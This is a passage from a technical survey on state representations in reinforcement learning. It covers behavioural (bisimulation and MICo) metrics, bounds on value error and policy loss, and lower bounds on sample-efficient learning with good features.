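This distance does not take a maximum over actions, so it no longer compares turning left at L with turning left at R. Under the optimal policy the agent receives a reward of 1 at both L and R, so $d_\pi(L,R) = 0$ and therefore $d_\pi(A,B) = 0$. If the agent turns correctly with probability $p_L$ at L and $p_R$ at R, then $d_\pi(L,R) = |p_L - p_R|$. The distance is positive only when the agent is more likely to turn correctly at one junction than at the other, so it is 0 for an agent that picks a direction by coin toss at both junctions, as it is for one that always turns correctly.

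An encoder that reproduced the optimal policy's distances exactly would give L and R the same vector, so the agent could no longer carry out the optimal policy and would again collect 0.5 at the merged junction. In practice, researchers usually also train the encoder on the agent's own action values, which differ between L and R.

Whether the distance removes noise also depends on the policy. Suppose a policy turns left under a red lamp and right under a blue one. At L it collects 1 under red and 0 under blue, so two copies of L that differ only in the lamp are at distance 1. The distance is correct for this policy, whose reward depends on the lamp. But an encoder that matches it will keep the lamp's colour, which the agent needs to go on choosing its turns by the lamp. If the lamp kept its colour from one step to the next, the difference would also spread back to earlier states, and the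 two copies of A would be 0.9 apart.

Luo and colleagues prove that exogenous noise does not affect the on-policy metric if the policy has the same action probabilities in all observations that share a task-relevant state. The coupling from the earlier proof then works if both sides also share the sampled action. If the action probabilities depend on the noise, the two sides cannot always share an action.

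They add that even an optimal policy can react to noise if two actions are equally good. Suppose that at a junction, turning left gives a reward of 0.9 and ends the episode, while turning right gives no reward and leads to a room where every action gives a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, both turns have value 0.9, so a policy that turns left under red and right under blue is optimal. The immediate rewards differ by 0.9, and the distance between the end of the episode and the room is 1, so the two copies of the junction are at distance $0.9 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.8$. Exact ties may be uncommon, but a nearly optimal policy can behave this way wherever two actions are almost equally good. Training until the policy is optimal therefore does not guarantee that the metric will ignore the noise.

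### Sampling the next states independently

The on-policy metric still requires the Wasserstein distance between two distributions of next states, which is the smallest expected distance under any coupling of the two. An agent doesn't know those distributions and has only samples from them. The simple approach is to take one recorded step from each state and use the distance between the two next states. On average, this gives the expected distance when next states are paired independently, which is usually higher than the Wasserstein distance.

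Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021), in *MICo*, make this random pairing the definition. Their distance, whose name stands for "matching under independent couplings", is

$$U^\pi(x,y) = |R^\pi(x) - R^\pi(y)| + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[U^\pi(x',y')\big],$$

where $x'$ and $y'$ are independent draws from $P^\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ and $P^\pi(\cdot \mid y)$. Repeated application converges to one answer for the same reason as before. Random pairing is one possible shipping plan, so $U^\pi$ is never smaller than the on-policy metric. Like that metric, it is at least as large as the difference in the policy's values.

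Castro and colleagues also show that the MICo distance $U^\pi$ is the value function of a task whose states are pairs $(x,y)$. The two states in a pair evolve independently, and the reward is $|R^\pi(x) - R^\pi(y)|$. Standard methods for estimating a policy's value can therefore also estimate MICo. After observing a step from $x$ to $x'$ with reward $r$ and a step from $y$ to $y'$ with reward $\tilde r$, the agent moves its estimate of $U(x,y)$ a little towards $|r - \tilde r| + \gamma U(x',y')$.

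Their proof that this update converges requires rewards that depend only on the state, because otherwise the sampled reward term can be wrong on average. For example, an agent that chooses actions by coin toss has an expected reward of 0.5 at both L and R, so the reward term should be 0. But each sampled reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so two samples differ by 0.5 on average.

Random pairing has a strange consequence, which appears in state A under the policy that turns by lamp colour. The lamp at L will be red or blue with equal odds, so a payoff of 1 or 0 follows A with equal odds. To compute the distance from A to itself, MICo draws two next states independently. They agree half the time, at distance 0, and disagree half the time, at distance 1. Hence

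$$U^\pi(A,A) = 0 + 0.9 \times (0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 1) = 0.45.$$

The Wasserstein distance would match red with red and blue with blue, giving a distance of 0. Castro and colleagues use the term diffuse metric for a distance that is symmetric, never negative and obeys the triangle inequality, but may be positive between a state and itself. They state that this self-distance is 0 only if the policy and the environment together produce a deterministic sequence of states. That is slightly too strict, because the self-distance measures randomness in future rewards. Under the optimal policy, the lamp still changes at random but never affects the reward, so A is at distance 0 from itself.

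This matters for noise removal. As Luo and colleagues point out, MICo generally doesn't put two observations with the same task-relevant state at distance 0. If the policy ignores the noise, however, nothing in the definition of $U^\pi$ depends on the noise, so the distance between the two observations is the self-distance of the state they share. Subtracting self-distances would therefore bring it to 0. Castro and colleagues do subtract them, for a different reason: the distance from a vector to itself is always 0, so distances between an encoder's output vectors cannot represent a self-distance of 0.45. Their reduced distance is

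$$\Pi U^\pi(x,y) = U^\pi(x,y) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(U^\pi(x,x) + U^\pi(y,y)\big).$$

The drawback of the subtraction is that the reduced distance between two states can be smaller than their difference in value. In one counterexample, state $x$ gives a reward of 1 at every step, then either repeats or moves to $y$, an absorbing state with zero reward, with equal probability. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the two states differ in value by about 1.8, but the reduced distance between them is only 1.29.

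Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2023) later showed in *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* that each state can be assigned a point in a vector space so that the squared distance between two states' points equals their reduced distance. The reduced distance is the difference in expected reward plus $\gamma$ times the squared distance between the average points of the next states. It therefore compares the next-state distributions by their averages instead of matching their members, as Wasserstein does.

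The result also shows that an encoder could represent the reduced distance exactly, using vectors with as many entries as there are states. This is not possible for every distance, because many sets of distances fit no arrangement of points in ordinary space. Far fewer entries are enough if some distortion is acceptable. The paper's formula gives about 440 entries for a million distinguishable states, with distances correct to within 50%.

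In a small test, random pairing seemed to reduce accuracy very little. In a gridworld with four rooms, the 2021 paper built features of each state from the distances and used linear regression to fit a policy's true values. Features from the reduced distance did about as well as features from the on-policy metric.

### What each distance costs to compute

*Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) identifies the Wasserstein term as the part that makes the bisimulation metric slow to compute. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, each round requires solving a transport problem for every pair of states and every action, $n^2 k$ in all. *MICo* gives the practical complexity of one such problem as about $n^3$. The on-policy metric needs no separate calculation for each action, and MICo replaces the transport problem with a plain average over $n^2$ pairs of next states.

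| Distance | Steps per round, roughly | For 1,000 states and 4 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation metric | $k n^5$ | $4 \times 10^{15}$ |
| On-policy bisimulation metric | $n^5$ | $10^{15}$ |
| MICo | $n^4$ | $10^{12}$ |

MICo's computational advantage over the on-policy metric depends on how much computation a single transport problem is estimated to take. Ferns and colleagues use $n^2 \log n$, which means the on-policy metric takes only about $\log n$ times as much computation as MICo, or roughly 7 times as much for 1,000 states.

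Ferns and colleagues also tried a faster variant, which treats any two states that are not bisimilar as equally far apart when it compares transition probabilities. On a grid of 25 cells it ran 100 to 10,000 times faster. But at a high discount factor, as they raised the distance threshold for merging states, it went abruptly from merging nothing to merging everything. It does not capture when two states are nearly the same, which was the reason for wanting a distance.

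If each action has only one possible outcome, there is only one way to move the probability from one next state to the other, so the Wasserstein term is the distance between them. Castro (2019) uses this to compute the original metric from samples. He starts every estimate at 0 and raises the estimate for a pair of states whenever a sampled step from each, with the same action, gives a larger value. The estimates converge to the exact metric if the agent keeps sampling every pair of states with every action.

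Newer algorithms also reduce the computation needed when outcomes are random. Calo, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently*, show that for a fixed policy the metric is the smallest expected difference between two random sequences of states, over all ways of matching them in which neither sequence anticipates the other's future. Their algorithm improves the transport plans and the distances together, instead of solving every transport problem in full each round. The total computation is about that of solving one approximate transport problem for each pair of states.

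Some algorithms also no longer need known transition probabilities. SOMCOT, published in 2025, estimates the fixed-policy metric from sampled transitions alone. *Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics* (Calo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on it with an exact formula for how the distance changes with a model's parameters, so that a model can learn by reducing its distance from the real process. Estimating the metric from samples weakens one of the original reasons for MICo, but only for tasks with a finite list of states. All these algorithms store a number for every pair of states, which is impossible when the states are camera images, so an agent that sees images must approximate the distances with a neural network.

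## From embedding error to value error and policy loss

A neural network that approximates behavioural distances gets some of them wrong, and an agent that merges nearly equivalent states ignores some real differences. Several theorems each bound either value error or policy loss in terms of an embedding error, such as a wrong distance or a wrong reward prediction. Value error is the gap between the value the agent computes from its representation and the true value. Policy loss is the reward the agent gives up in the real task by acting on the computed values.

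### Why distance limits the difference in value

Two states cannot differ in value by more than their behavioural distance. For the on-policy metric, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prove this by following values and distances through the same rounds of computation. Let $V_n$ and $d_n$ be the results after $n$ rounds. Both are 0 everywhere at the start, so the claim $|V_n(s_1) - V_n(s_2)| \le d_n(s_1,s_2)$ holds for $n = 0$. If it holds after $n$ rounds, the next round gives

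$$V_{n+1}(s_1) - V_{n+1}(s_2) = \big(R^\pi(s_1) - R^\pi(s_2)\big) + \gamma\,\big(\mathbb{E}[V_n(s_1')] - \mathbb{E}[V_n(s_2')]\big).$$

The first bracket is the difference in reward, which also appears in the distance. For the second, match the possible next states of $s_1$ with those of $s_2$ by any coupling. The matching leaves both averages unchanged, so the difference between them equals the average difference within matched pairs, and each pair differs in value by at most its distance $d_n$. The second bracket is therefore at most the expected distance under that coupling. This is true of every coupling, including the one with the smallest expected distance, which is the Wasserstein distance. Adding the two parts gives at most $d_{n+1}(s_1,s_2)$, so the claim holds after every round and in the limit:

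$$|V^\pi(s_1) - V^\pi(s_2)| \le d_\pi(s_1,s_2).$$

The original metric, which takes a maximum over actions, gives a stronger result: $|Q^*(s_1,a) - Q^*(s_2,a)| \le d(s_1,s_2)$ for every action $a$. The same steps work for each action separately, because two maxima never differ by more than the largest difference for a single action. In the junction task, turning left is worth 1 at L and 0 at R, so the distance between L and R must be at least 1, and it is exactly 1. The on-policy metric bounds only the difference in the policy's own value. Both junctions are worth 1 under the best policy, so a distance of 0 satisfies its bound.

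The argument also needs the metric to look at least as far ahead as the value function. Suppose the metric discounts the next-state term by $c$ instead of $\gamma$, with $c < \gamma$. For rewards between 0 and 1, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong then have to add

$$\frac{2(\gamma - c)}{(1-\gamma)(1-c)}$$

to the right-hand side. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $c = 0.98$ this term is already 100, which is the largest value any state can have. Yet they report surprisingly strong experimental results with $c$ below $\gamma$, so a method can work well where its bound is empty.

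### Merging states that are nearly alike

Suppose an encoder sorts states into groups in which any two members are at most $2\epsilon$ apart. The merged problem treats each group as one state and gives it a weighted average of its members' rewards and transition probabilities. Ferns and colleagues proved a bound on the value error for the original metric, which with weights 1 and $\gamma$ becomes

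$$|V^*(s) - \tilde V^*(\phi(s))| \le \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\tilde V^*$ is the optimal value in the merged problem. To see why, call the largest value error anywhere $E$ and compare one action in a state $s$ with the same action in its group. If both used the true values of the next states, the results would differ by at most $2\epsilon$, because every member of the group is within $2\epsilon$ of $s$. The merged problem uses its own values for the next states, which adds an error of at most $\gamma E$. So $E \le 2\epsilon + \gamma E$, and solving for $E$ gives the bound.

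With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the value error is at most 2 out of a possible 100. Zhang and colleagues write the same bound as $2\epsilon / \big((1-\gamma)(1-c)\big)$, because they weight the metric's two terms by $1-c$ and $c$. With $c = 0.99$ and the same $\gamma$ and $\epsilon$, their formula gives 200. The two results are consistent because the largest possible distance is 1 on their scale and 100 with weights 1 and $\gamma$, so an error of 0.01 is a hundred times as large relative to the maximum on their scale.

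Abel and colleagues avoid the metric altogether and limit the differences within a group directly. Let $\eta_R$ be the largest difference in reward between two members of a group under the same action. Let $\eta_P$ be the largest difference in their probabilities of reaching each group next, summed over the groups. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, carry the argument over to episodes of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1. Working backwards from the end, each step adds a reward error of at most $\eta_R$ and a transition error of at most $\eta_P$ times the most that the remaining steps can pay. The total is at most

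$$H\eta_R + \tfrac{1}{2}H^2\eta_P.$$

This expression bounds the difference between the real and merged problems in their optimal values and in the value of any policy that acts on the groups alone. Neither difference is the policy loss, and a large value error may not reduce the reward at all. If a model overstates every reward by 0.5 in a task that never ends, its values at $\gamma = 0.99$ are 50 too high, but the ranking of actions is unchanged. A small error can reduce the reward if it reverses a ranking. Suppose two routes are worth 0.84 and 0.80, and the agent estimates them at 0.81 and 0.83. It takes the worse route and loses 0.04, although each estimate was off by only 0.03.

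To get from one quantity to the other, Kandemir and Çelikok split the policy loss into three differences:

1. the real optimal value minus the merged optimal value;
2. the merged optimal value minus the merged value of the agent's policy;
3. the merged value of the agent's policy minus its real value.

If an agent plans perfectly in the merged problem, the middle difference is 0. The other two can each be as large as the bound, so the agent may still lose up to twice the bound. With $\eta_R = \eta_P = 0.01$, the bound is 0.6 out of a possible 10 for a 10-step episode, but 51 out of 100 for a 100-step episode. The limit on the policy loss is then 102, more than the 100 the agent could possibly lose.

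Kandemir and Çelikok prove that the bound is tight up to a constant factor, so a better proof can't remove the square of $H$. An example shows where the square comes from. An agent earns a reward of 1 per step while a machine runs. At each step the machine is in one of two conditions at random. In one, lever $a$ is safe and lever $b$ wrecks the machine with probability 0.005, and in the other the levers swap roles. An agent that can tell the conditions apart never breaks the machine. An agent whose encoder merges them has to guess, so it breaks the machine with probability 0.0025 per step. Over 100 steps it earns 88.6 on average instead of 100, and over 200 steps 157.5 instead of 200. Doubling the length of the episode raises the loss from 11.4 to 42.5, nearly four times as much, because a longer episode has more chances of a breakdown and each breakdown loses more reward.

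Here $\eta_R = 0$ and $\eta_P = 0.01$, so the bound for 100 steps is 50, several times the actual loss. More experience doesn't help this agent, since it makes the same guesses in every episode. Kandemir and Çelikok show that in the worst case no agent that acts through a fixed set of groups can avoid such a recurring loss.

### Zero distance, half the reward

Zhang and colleagues use the merging bound to support a method that trains an encoder on the on-policy metric. Their Theorem 2 uses the on-policy metric of the optimal policy, and it fails on the junction task. That metric puts L and R at distance 0, so an encoder can merge them with $\epsilon = 0$, and the theorem then implies a value error of 0. But if the merged junction weights L and R equally, either turn gives an average reward of 0.5, while the true optimal value of L is 1.

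The theorem also fails with other weights. If L has weight $w$ and R has weight $1-w$, the reward for the better turn is the larger of $w$ and $1-w$, which is below 1 unless one junction has zero weight. Zhang and colleagues define the reward as a function of the state alone, whereas here it depends on the turn. If the reward of 1 is moved into a room behind the correct turn, the same failure occurs one step later.

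The proof's first inequality comes from Ferns and colleagues, who derived it for the metric with a maximum over actions. Their derivation compares a state with each member of its group under the same action, and only the maximum guarantees that all these differences are small. The on-policy distance instead compares turning left at L with turning right at R. With the original metric, L and R are 1 apart, so merging them requires $2\epsilon = 1$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the bound on the value error is then 10, which holds, although the actual error is 0.5.

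For the same reason, Zhang and colleagues' remark that closer states are more likely to share their best actions does not hold for L and R, which are at distance 0 but have opposite best actions. Their Theorem 5 still holds. It bounds the difference in $V^*$ between two states by their distance, and the on-policy metric is enough for that because $V^*$ is the value of the optimal policy.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong avoid the problem by stating their merging bound for the value of a fixed policy. Their merged problem averages the policy's rewards and transitions over the states in each group. Under the best policy, the reward is 1 at both L and R, so the merged junction has value 1, the value error is 0, and the theorem holds. But this assumes that the policy still turns left at L and right at R, which an agent that sees only the merged code cannot do. The bound covers the error in predicting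 a given policy's value, so it does not limit the reward lost by choosing a policy in the merged problem.

Zhang and colleagues also train the encoder on the agent's action values, which differ between L and R, but their theorem does not cover this part of the training.

### Imperfect distances and learned dynamics

The bounds so far assume exact distances. An agent has to estimate them, usually with a learned model of the rewards and of how states follow one another. Zhang and colleagues allow for this by adding the worst error in any distance to $\epsilon$, which leaves the problem with L and R in place. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong treat the sources of error separately, again for a fixed policy. They form groups of states whose representations lie within $2\hat\epsilon$ of one another, and they show that

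$$|V^\pi(s) - \tilde V^\pi(\phi(s))| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(2\hat\epsilon + \mathcal{E}_\phi + \frac{2}{1-c}\,\mathcal{E}_r + \frac{2c}{1-c}\,\mathcal{E}_P\Big),$$

for a metric that weights the reward term by 1 and the next-state term by $c$, with $c$ at least $\gamma$. Here $\mathcal{E}_\phi$ is the worst gap between the representation's distances and the distances that the learned model implies. $\mathcal{E}_r$ is the worst error in predicted reward, and $\mathcal{E}_P$ is the worst Wasserstein distance between the true and the predicted next states, in units of the on-policy metric. The table gives the factor by which the bound multiplies each error when $c = \gamma$.

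| Error | Factor at $\gamma = 0.9$ | Factor at $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the groups, $\hat\epsilon$ | 20 | 200 |
| Distances between representations, $\mathcal{E}_\phi$ | 10 | 100 |
| Predicted reward, $\mathcal{E}_r$ | 200 | 20,000 |
| Predicted next states, $\mathcal{E}_P$ | 180 | 19,800 |

If all four errors are 0.01, the bound at $\gamma = 0.9$ is 4.1, where the largest possible error is 10. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound is 401, which exceeds the largest possible error of 100, and the reward error would have to fall to 0.00005 to contribute 1 to the bound. Model errors have such a large effect because they add up over the steps that the distance looks ahead, and the resulting errors in distance then add up over the steps that the value sums over.

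Choosing $c$ below $\gamma$ shrinks the factors on the model errors but adds a term, because the metric then discounts the future more steeply than the value function does. This is a reason to try a smaller $c$ when the model is poor, though at $\gamma = 0.99$ the extra term alone is so large that the bound can't be used to choose $c$. The bound also assumes that the learned model yields a well-defined, finite distance, which may not hold if the model predicts vectors outside the range of real representations.

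### Errors in predicted rewards and next representations

Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, limit value error without computing the distance between any pair of states. Alongside the encoder $\phi$, their agent learns a small model that predicts, from a representation and an action, the reward $\bar R$ and the distribution $\bar P$ of the next representation. Two numbers describe how wrong the model can be:

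$$L_R = \max_{s,a} |R(s,a) - \bar R(\phi(s),a)|, \qquad L_P = \max_{s,a} W_1\big(\phi P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, \bar P(\cdot \mid \phi(s),a)\big).$$

$\phi P(\cdot \mid s,a)$ is the distribution of the representation that the encoder actually produces at the next state, and $W_1$ here uses the distance between vectors. The bound also needs a Lipschitz constant $K$, which is the most that a policy's value in the model can change per unit of distance between two representations. For any policy that chooses its actions from the representation,

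$$|Q^\pi(s,a) - \bar Q^\pi(\phi(s),a)| \le \frac{L_R + \gamma K L_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

The proof again lets $E$ be the largest value error and bounds it by expanding the value one step ahead. The predicted reward is wrong by at most $L_R$. The predicted next representation is off by $L_P$ on average, which changes the value by at most $K L_P$. Even at the correct next representation, the model's value may be wrong by up to $E$. Discounting the last two errors gives $E \le L_R + \gamma K L_P + \gamma E$, and solving for $E$ gives the bound.

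It follows that the true values of two states differ by at most $K$ times the distance between their representations, plus twice the bound, because the model may be wrong about each state. If both errors are 0, two states with the same vector have the same value under every such policy, for every action.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and both errors are 0.01. With $K = 1$ the bound is $(0.01 + 0.0099)/0.01$, about 2 out of a possible 100. With $K = 100$ it is $(0.01 + 0.99)/0.01 = 100$ and carries no information. A constant of 100 may look extreme, but it arises easily. Gelada and colleagues show that the optimal policy of the model has

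$$K = \frac{K_R}{1 - \gamma K_P},$$

where $K_R$ limits how fast the predicted reward changes with the representation. $K_P$ limits how far apart two nearby representations can be after one step, relative to their distance before it. In the table below $K_R = 1$.

| $K_P$ | $K$ | Value error at most | Policy loss at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 10.1 | 20.2 |
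| 1 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The last row describes an ordinary model, in which nearby representations stay the same distance apart. The formula requires $K_P$ below $1/\gamma$, about 1.01 here, so it gives no constant for a task such as balancing a pole, where small differences grow quickly. Gelada and colleagues call the requirement relatively strong, but note that tasks with a limited number of steps do not need it.

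The policy loss is at most twice the value error, because the optimal value in the model can be lower than the real one by up to that error, and the model's optimal policy can be worth less in reality than in the model by up to the same amount.

$L_P$ cannot be judged by itself, because halving every vector that the encoder produces halves $L_P$ but doubles $K$, which leaves the bound unchanged. Zhang and colleagues point out that DeepMDP has to assume a smooth model, and present bisimulation distances as a way to guarantee one. If distances between representations equal the bisimulation metric, the first inequality of this section gives $K = 1$. But these distances can be as large as 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$, so keeping $L_P$ at 0.01 requires great precision.

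Measuring transition errors by differences in probability, regardless of how far apart the outcomes are, also avoids the smoothness assumption. Every policy then has a constant of at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ for rewards between 0 and 1, which is again 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. With this measure, states with similar vectors are no longer guaranteed to have similar values.

Unlike the on-policy distance, the DeepMDP errors reflect the harm in merging L and R. A merged code gets a single reward prediction for turning left, but the reward is 1 at L and 0 at R, so the prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 at one of them. $L_R$ is therefore at least 0.5, and the bound on the value error is at least 5 at $\gamma = 0.9$. More generally, Gelada and colleagues show that when the errors are small, any two states with the same vector are close in the original bisimulation metric, which takes the maximum over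 actions.

In a small experiment, the measured value error and its theoretical bound both fell during training. An agent moved around a ring-shaped track that it saw as a 32-by-32 image, and the model compressed each image to two numbers. The researchers ran the same actions for 1,000 steps in the real environment and in the model, and compared the rewards. They drew the training data evenly from all possible states and actions, so the experiment supports the bound only under the favourable condition that no region is missing from the data.

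### Errors on the data and errors at new observations

All these bounds use the largest error over every state, and most of them over every action too, but training minimises the average error on the data the agent has collected. Gelada and colleagues acknowledge that in large tasks an agent often has no data from many regions, so it can't measure the largest error. In a game that is hard to explore, for example, the agent may never reach most rooms.

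They therefore also prove a version for averages. If the two errors are averaged over the states and actions that a policy visits in the long run, the average value error over those states and actions is still at most $(L_R + \gamma K L_P)/(1-\gamma)$. The one-step argument still works because, in the long run, the states that follow the visited ones have the same distribution as the visited states.

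Errors in rare states can be large even when the average error is small. A state that accounts for 1% of the steps can have an error a hundred times the average if there is no error elsewhere. The averaged bound on the value difference between two states therefore multiplies the error term by the sum of the reciprocals of their visiting frequencies. With average errors of 0.01, $K = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the average value error is at most 2. The true values of two states with the same vector can then differ by up to 40 if the policy spends 10% of its steps in each, and by up to 400 if it spends 1% in each. There is no limit for a state that the policy never visits.

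The averages must also come from the policy being evaluated. Suppose an agent learns from recordings of an expert in the junction task and merges L with R. The recordings contain left turns at L and right turns at R, all with a reward of 1. A model that predicts a reward of 1 for both turns at the merged junction is right on every recorded step, so both average errors are 0. But an agent acting on the merged code can do no better than guess, so its expected return from the start is 0.45 instead of 0.9. The theorem still holds, because under the agent's own policy half the turns are wrong and the average reward error at the junction is 0.5. An agent that keeps improving its policy faces a milder form of this problem, since earlier policies collected much of its data.

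New observations raise the same difficulty. The earlier encoder outputs the correct code for every red or blue lamp but gives R the code of L under a green one. On the training images, the predicted rewards and next representations can be exactly right, in which case any bound computed from those images is 0. Under the green lamp, the model predicts a reward of 0 for turning right at R, where the true reward is 1. Once the list of states includes green lamps, the largest reward error is 1 and the bound at $\gamma = 0.9$ is at least 10.

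In an exogenous block MDP, a bound that holds for familiar observations carries over unchanged to observations with new noise if the encoder's output depends only on the task-relevant state under both familiar and new noise. The reward and the distribution of the next representation depend only on the task-relevant state and the action, so both prediction errors at a new observation equal those at a familiar observation of the same task-relevant state.

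That premise is the invariance that Zelezetsky and colleagues found missing in an encoder trained on a single look. The bounds show what follows if an encoder is invariant to unseen noise, but they give no reason to expect training on a limited range of noise to produce that invariance. If the test noise instead comes from the same distribution as the training noise, the average error on enough training data is a fair estimate of the average error at test time, as long as the policy stays the same.

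## Why representing values accurately does not guarantee learning from few samples

The bounds on value error apply to an agent that already has its predictions of rewards, next states or distances. They don't limit how much experience the agent needs to learn those predictions. A representation may be able to express the right values and still leave the agent with no way to learn them from a practical number of samples.

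Theorists usually study this gap with a fixed representation. Each pair of state and action has a vector $\phi(s,a)$ of $d$ numbers, called features, and the agent predicts a value as a weighted sum of them, $Q(s,a) \approx \theta \cdot \phi(s,a)$. The last layer of many deep reinforcement learning networks works the same way. The agent only has to learn the $d$ weights in $\theta$. In ordinary regression, a number of examples proportional to $d$ is enough to estimate them, but good features don't guarantee that reinforcement learning will need so few.

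### A reward hidden in a tree

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, show that an agent may need many samples to learn even when its representation captures values accurately. In their example, the agent starts at the root of a binary tree with $H$ levels and goes left or right at each step. One leaf gives a reward of 1, and every other state gives 0. With $H = 20$, the agent makes 19 choices and can end at any of $2^{19} = 524{,}288$ leaves. Nothing on the way down shows whether it is on the right path, so it has to try the leaves one by one, which takes about 262,000 episodes on average.

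Du and colleagues give each state a random vector of length 1. In many dimensions, such vectors are almost at right angles to each other, so the dot product of two different ones is close to 0, while the dot product of a vector with itself is 1. If the agent uses the rewarded leaf's vector as its weights, it predicts 1 for that leaf and nearly 0 for the others. About 10,500 features are enough to keep the error below 0.1 at each of the half a million leaves. The same construction works at every level and for every policy, because only one choice per level can lead to the reward.

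These features can express the values, but they don't help the agent search. They are random, so they contain no information about where the reward is, and the agent can't pick the right weights before it has found the leaf. In general, suppose the features express the values of every policy to within $\delta$. An algorithm that finds a policy within 0.5 of the best return, with probability 0.9, may still need a number of episodes of the order of

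$$\min\big(|S|,\; 2^H,\; e^{d\delta^2/16}\big),$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states.

The same lower bound holds if the features nearly express the reward and every transition probability. This condition is weaker than it sounds, because small errors in half a million probabilities can add up to a large total error. Du and colleagues note that if this total is small, known algorithms need only moderate amounts of data.

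Features that can express the best policy exactly don't solve the problem either. If a single feature is 1 for left and −1 for right, with a separate weight for each level, nineteen weights of 1 or −1 describe the best route exactly, but the agent still has to find the right combination among 524,288. Du and colleagues prove that the number of episodes needed can grow as $\min(2^H, 2^d)$ even if the features separate the best action from the others by a clear margin.

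All these bounds hold even if the agent knows every transition in advance. It can reach any leaf, but it doesn't know which one gives the reward. Demonstrations remove this difficulty. In this tree, an agent that watches an expert reach the rewarded leaf can follow the same path.

The tree is also a hard case for encoders that merge bisimilar states. Every state off the right path gives no reward whatever the agent does, so these states all form one group. The 20 states on the path stay separate, so the encoder would reduce more than a million states to 21 groups, and the agent would have only 42 group-action pairs to try. But the agent can't learn the encoder from rewards until it has found the leaf, because every reward before then is 0. A very small ideal representation can therefore take many samples to learn.

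### When the optimal values are exactly linear

The features in the tree represent $Q^*$ with a small error, and Du and colleagues left open whether features that represent it exactly would be enough for learning from few samples. Wen and Van Roy had already shown that exact features are enough when rewards and transitions are deterministic, because the agent then acts suboptimally at most $d$ times.

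Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, prove that exact features are not enough in general. Even with a simulator that it can query about any state and action, the agent needs a number of queries that is exponential in the number of features or in the length of the task, whichever gives the smaller number.

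In the construction, one secret action is the best choice in every state. Taking it gives a large reward, after which no further reward is available. Before the last step, any other action gives no reward and moves the agent on to the next step. At the last step, other actions can also give a reward, but only with a tiny probability that depends on how much their feature vectors overlap with the secret action's. The planner must either find the secret action by luck or detect these tiny probabilities.

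With an overlap of at most 0.25 between any two actions, the chance of a reward at the last of 50 steps is below one in 1.9 billion. Yet choosing the wrong action at the first step loses at least 0.25. With 2,000 features, the construction can include 6 million actions. Any planner that finds the secret action at least 72% of the time needs more than 400,000 queries on average in the worst case, although the task has only 2,000 unknown weights.

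The task is hard because values have to agree from one step to the next, so a difference too small to measure at the last step corresponds to a large one at the first. The same effect amplifies errors in the standard method, which fits the values by regression from the last step backwards. Weisz and colleagues show that its error can grow by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{2d}$ at each step, so the amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the number of steps. Windows on Theory's *Towards a Theory of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a set of notes on a lecture by Sham Kakade, describes even reinforcement learning's counterpart to linear regression as unsolved.

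This result depends on a very large set of actions, and Weisz and colleagues left the case of a few actions open. It also depends on the features expressing only the optimal values. If they express the values of every policy exactly, a planner with a simulator needs only a moderate number of queries, however many actions there are. *Online RL in Linearly $q^\pi$-Realizable MDPs* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for an agent without a simulator, provided that the agent learns which states to ignore. A representation that preserves $Q^\pi$ for every policy therefore keeps more than the agent needs to act well, but it can let the agent learn to act well from far fewer samples, an advantage that a comparison of optimal policies alone would miss.

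### How much error the agent accepts

Two replies to Du and colleagues examined the size of the error in the features. Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, consider a one-step version of the tree, in which the agent picks from a long list of actions and only one gives a reward. They observe that the result depends on $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, where $\epsilon$ is the error of the features. In the tree with 20 levels this quantity is about 10, and random features can be that accurate without containing any information about the reward. If a few features achieve a small error, they must contain some information about the reward.

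For a tolerance of 0.25, Van Roy and Dong guarantee efficient learning when $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ is at most 0.01. With 100 features ($d$) and an error ($\epsilon$) of 0.001, the agent finds a good enough action within about 2,800 trials, whether there are a thousand actions or a billion. Neither result covers values of $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ between 0.01 and the level that random features can reach.

*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) shows that the number of trials an agent needs depends on how much loss it accepts. To find an action whose value is within a small multiple of the representation error $\epsilon$ of the best, the agent may have to try almost every action. If it accepts a loss slightly above $2\epsilon(1+\sqrt{2d})$, where $d$ is the number of features, then $4d \log\log d + 16$ trials are enough. With 100 features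 and an error of 0.01, that means about 630 trials and a loss of at most about 0.3.

Their method tries a small set of actions whose feature vectors are well spread out, fits the weights by least squares, and predicts the rest. Because the measured vectors cover all directions, the fit magnifies the features' error by a factor of at most about $\sqrt{2d}$. This factor doesn't appear in supervised learning, because test examples come from the same distribution as training examples, so large errors on rare inputs hardly affect the average. But an agent looks for the action with the highest prediction, which may well be one of those rare inputs.

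For tasks with many steps, Lattimore and colleagues assume a simulator and features that express the values of every policy to within $\epsilon$. The loss is then of the order of $\epsilon\sqrt{d}/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $d = 100$ features and $\gamma = 0.99$, the multiplier on $\epsilon$ is 100,000, so the features must be extremely accurate for the guarantee to be useful.

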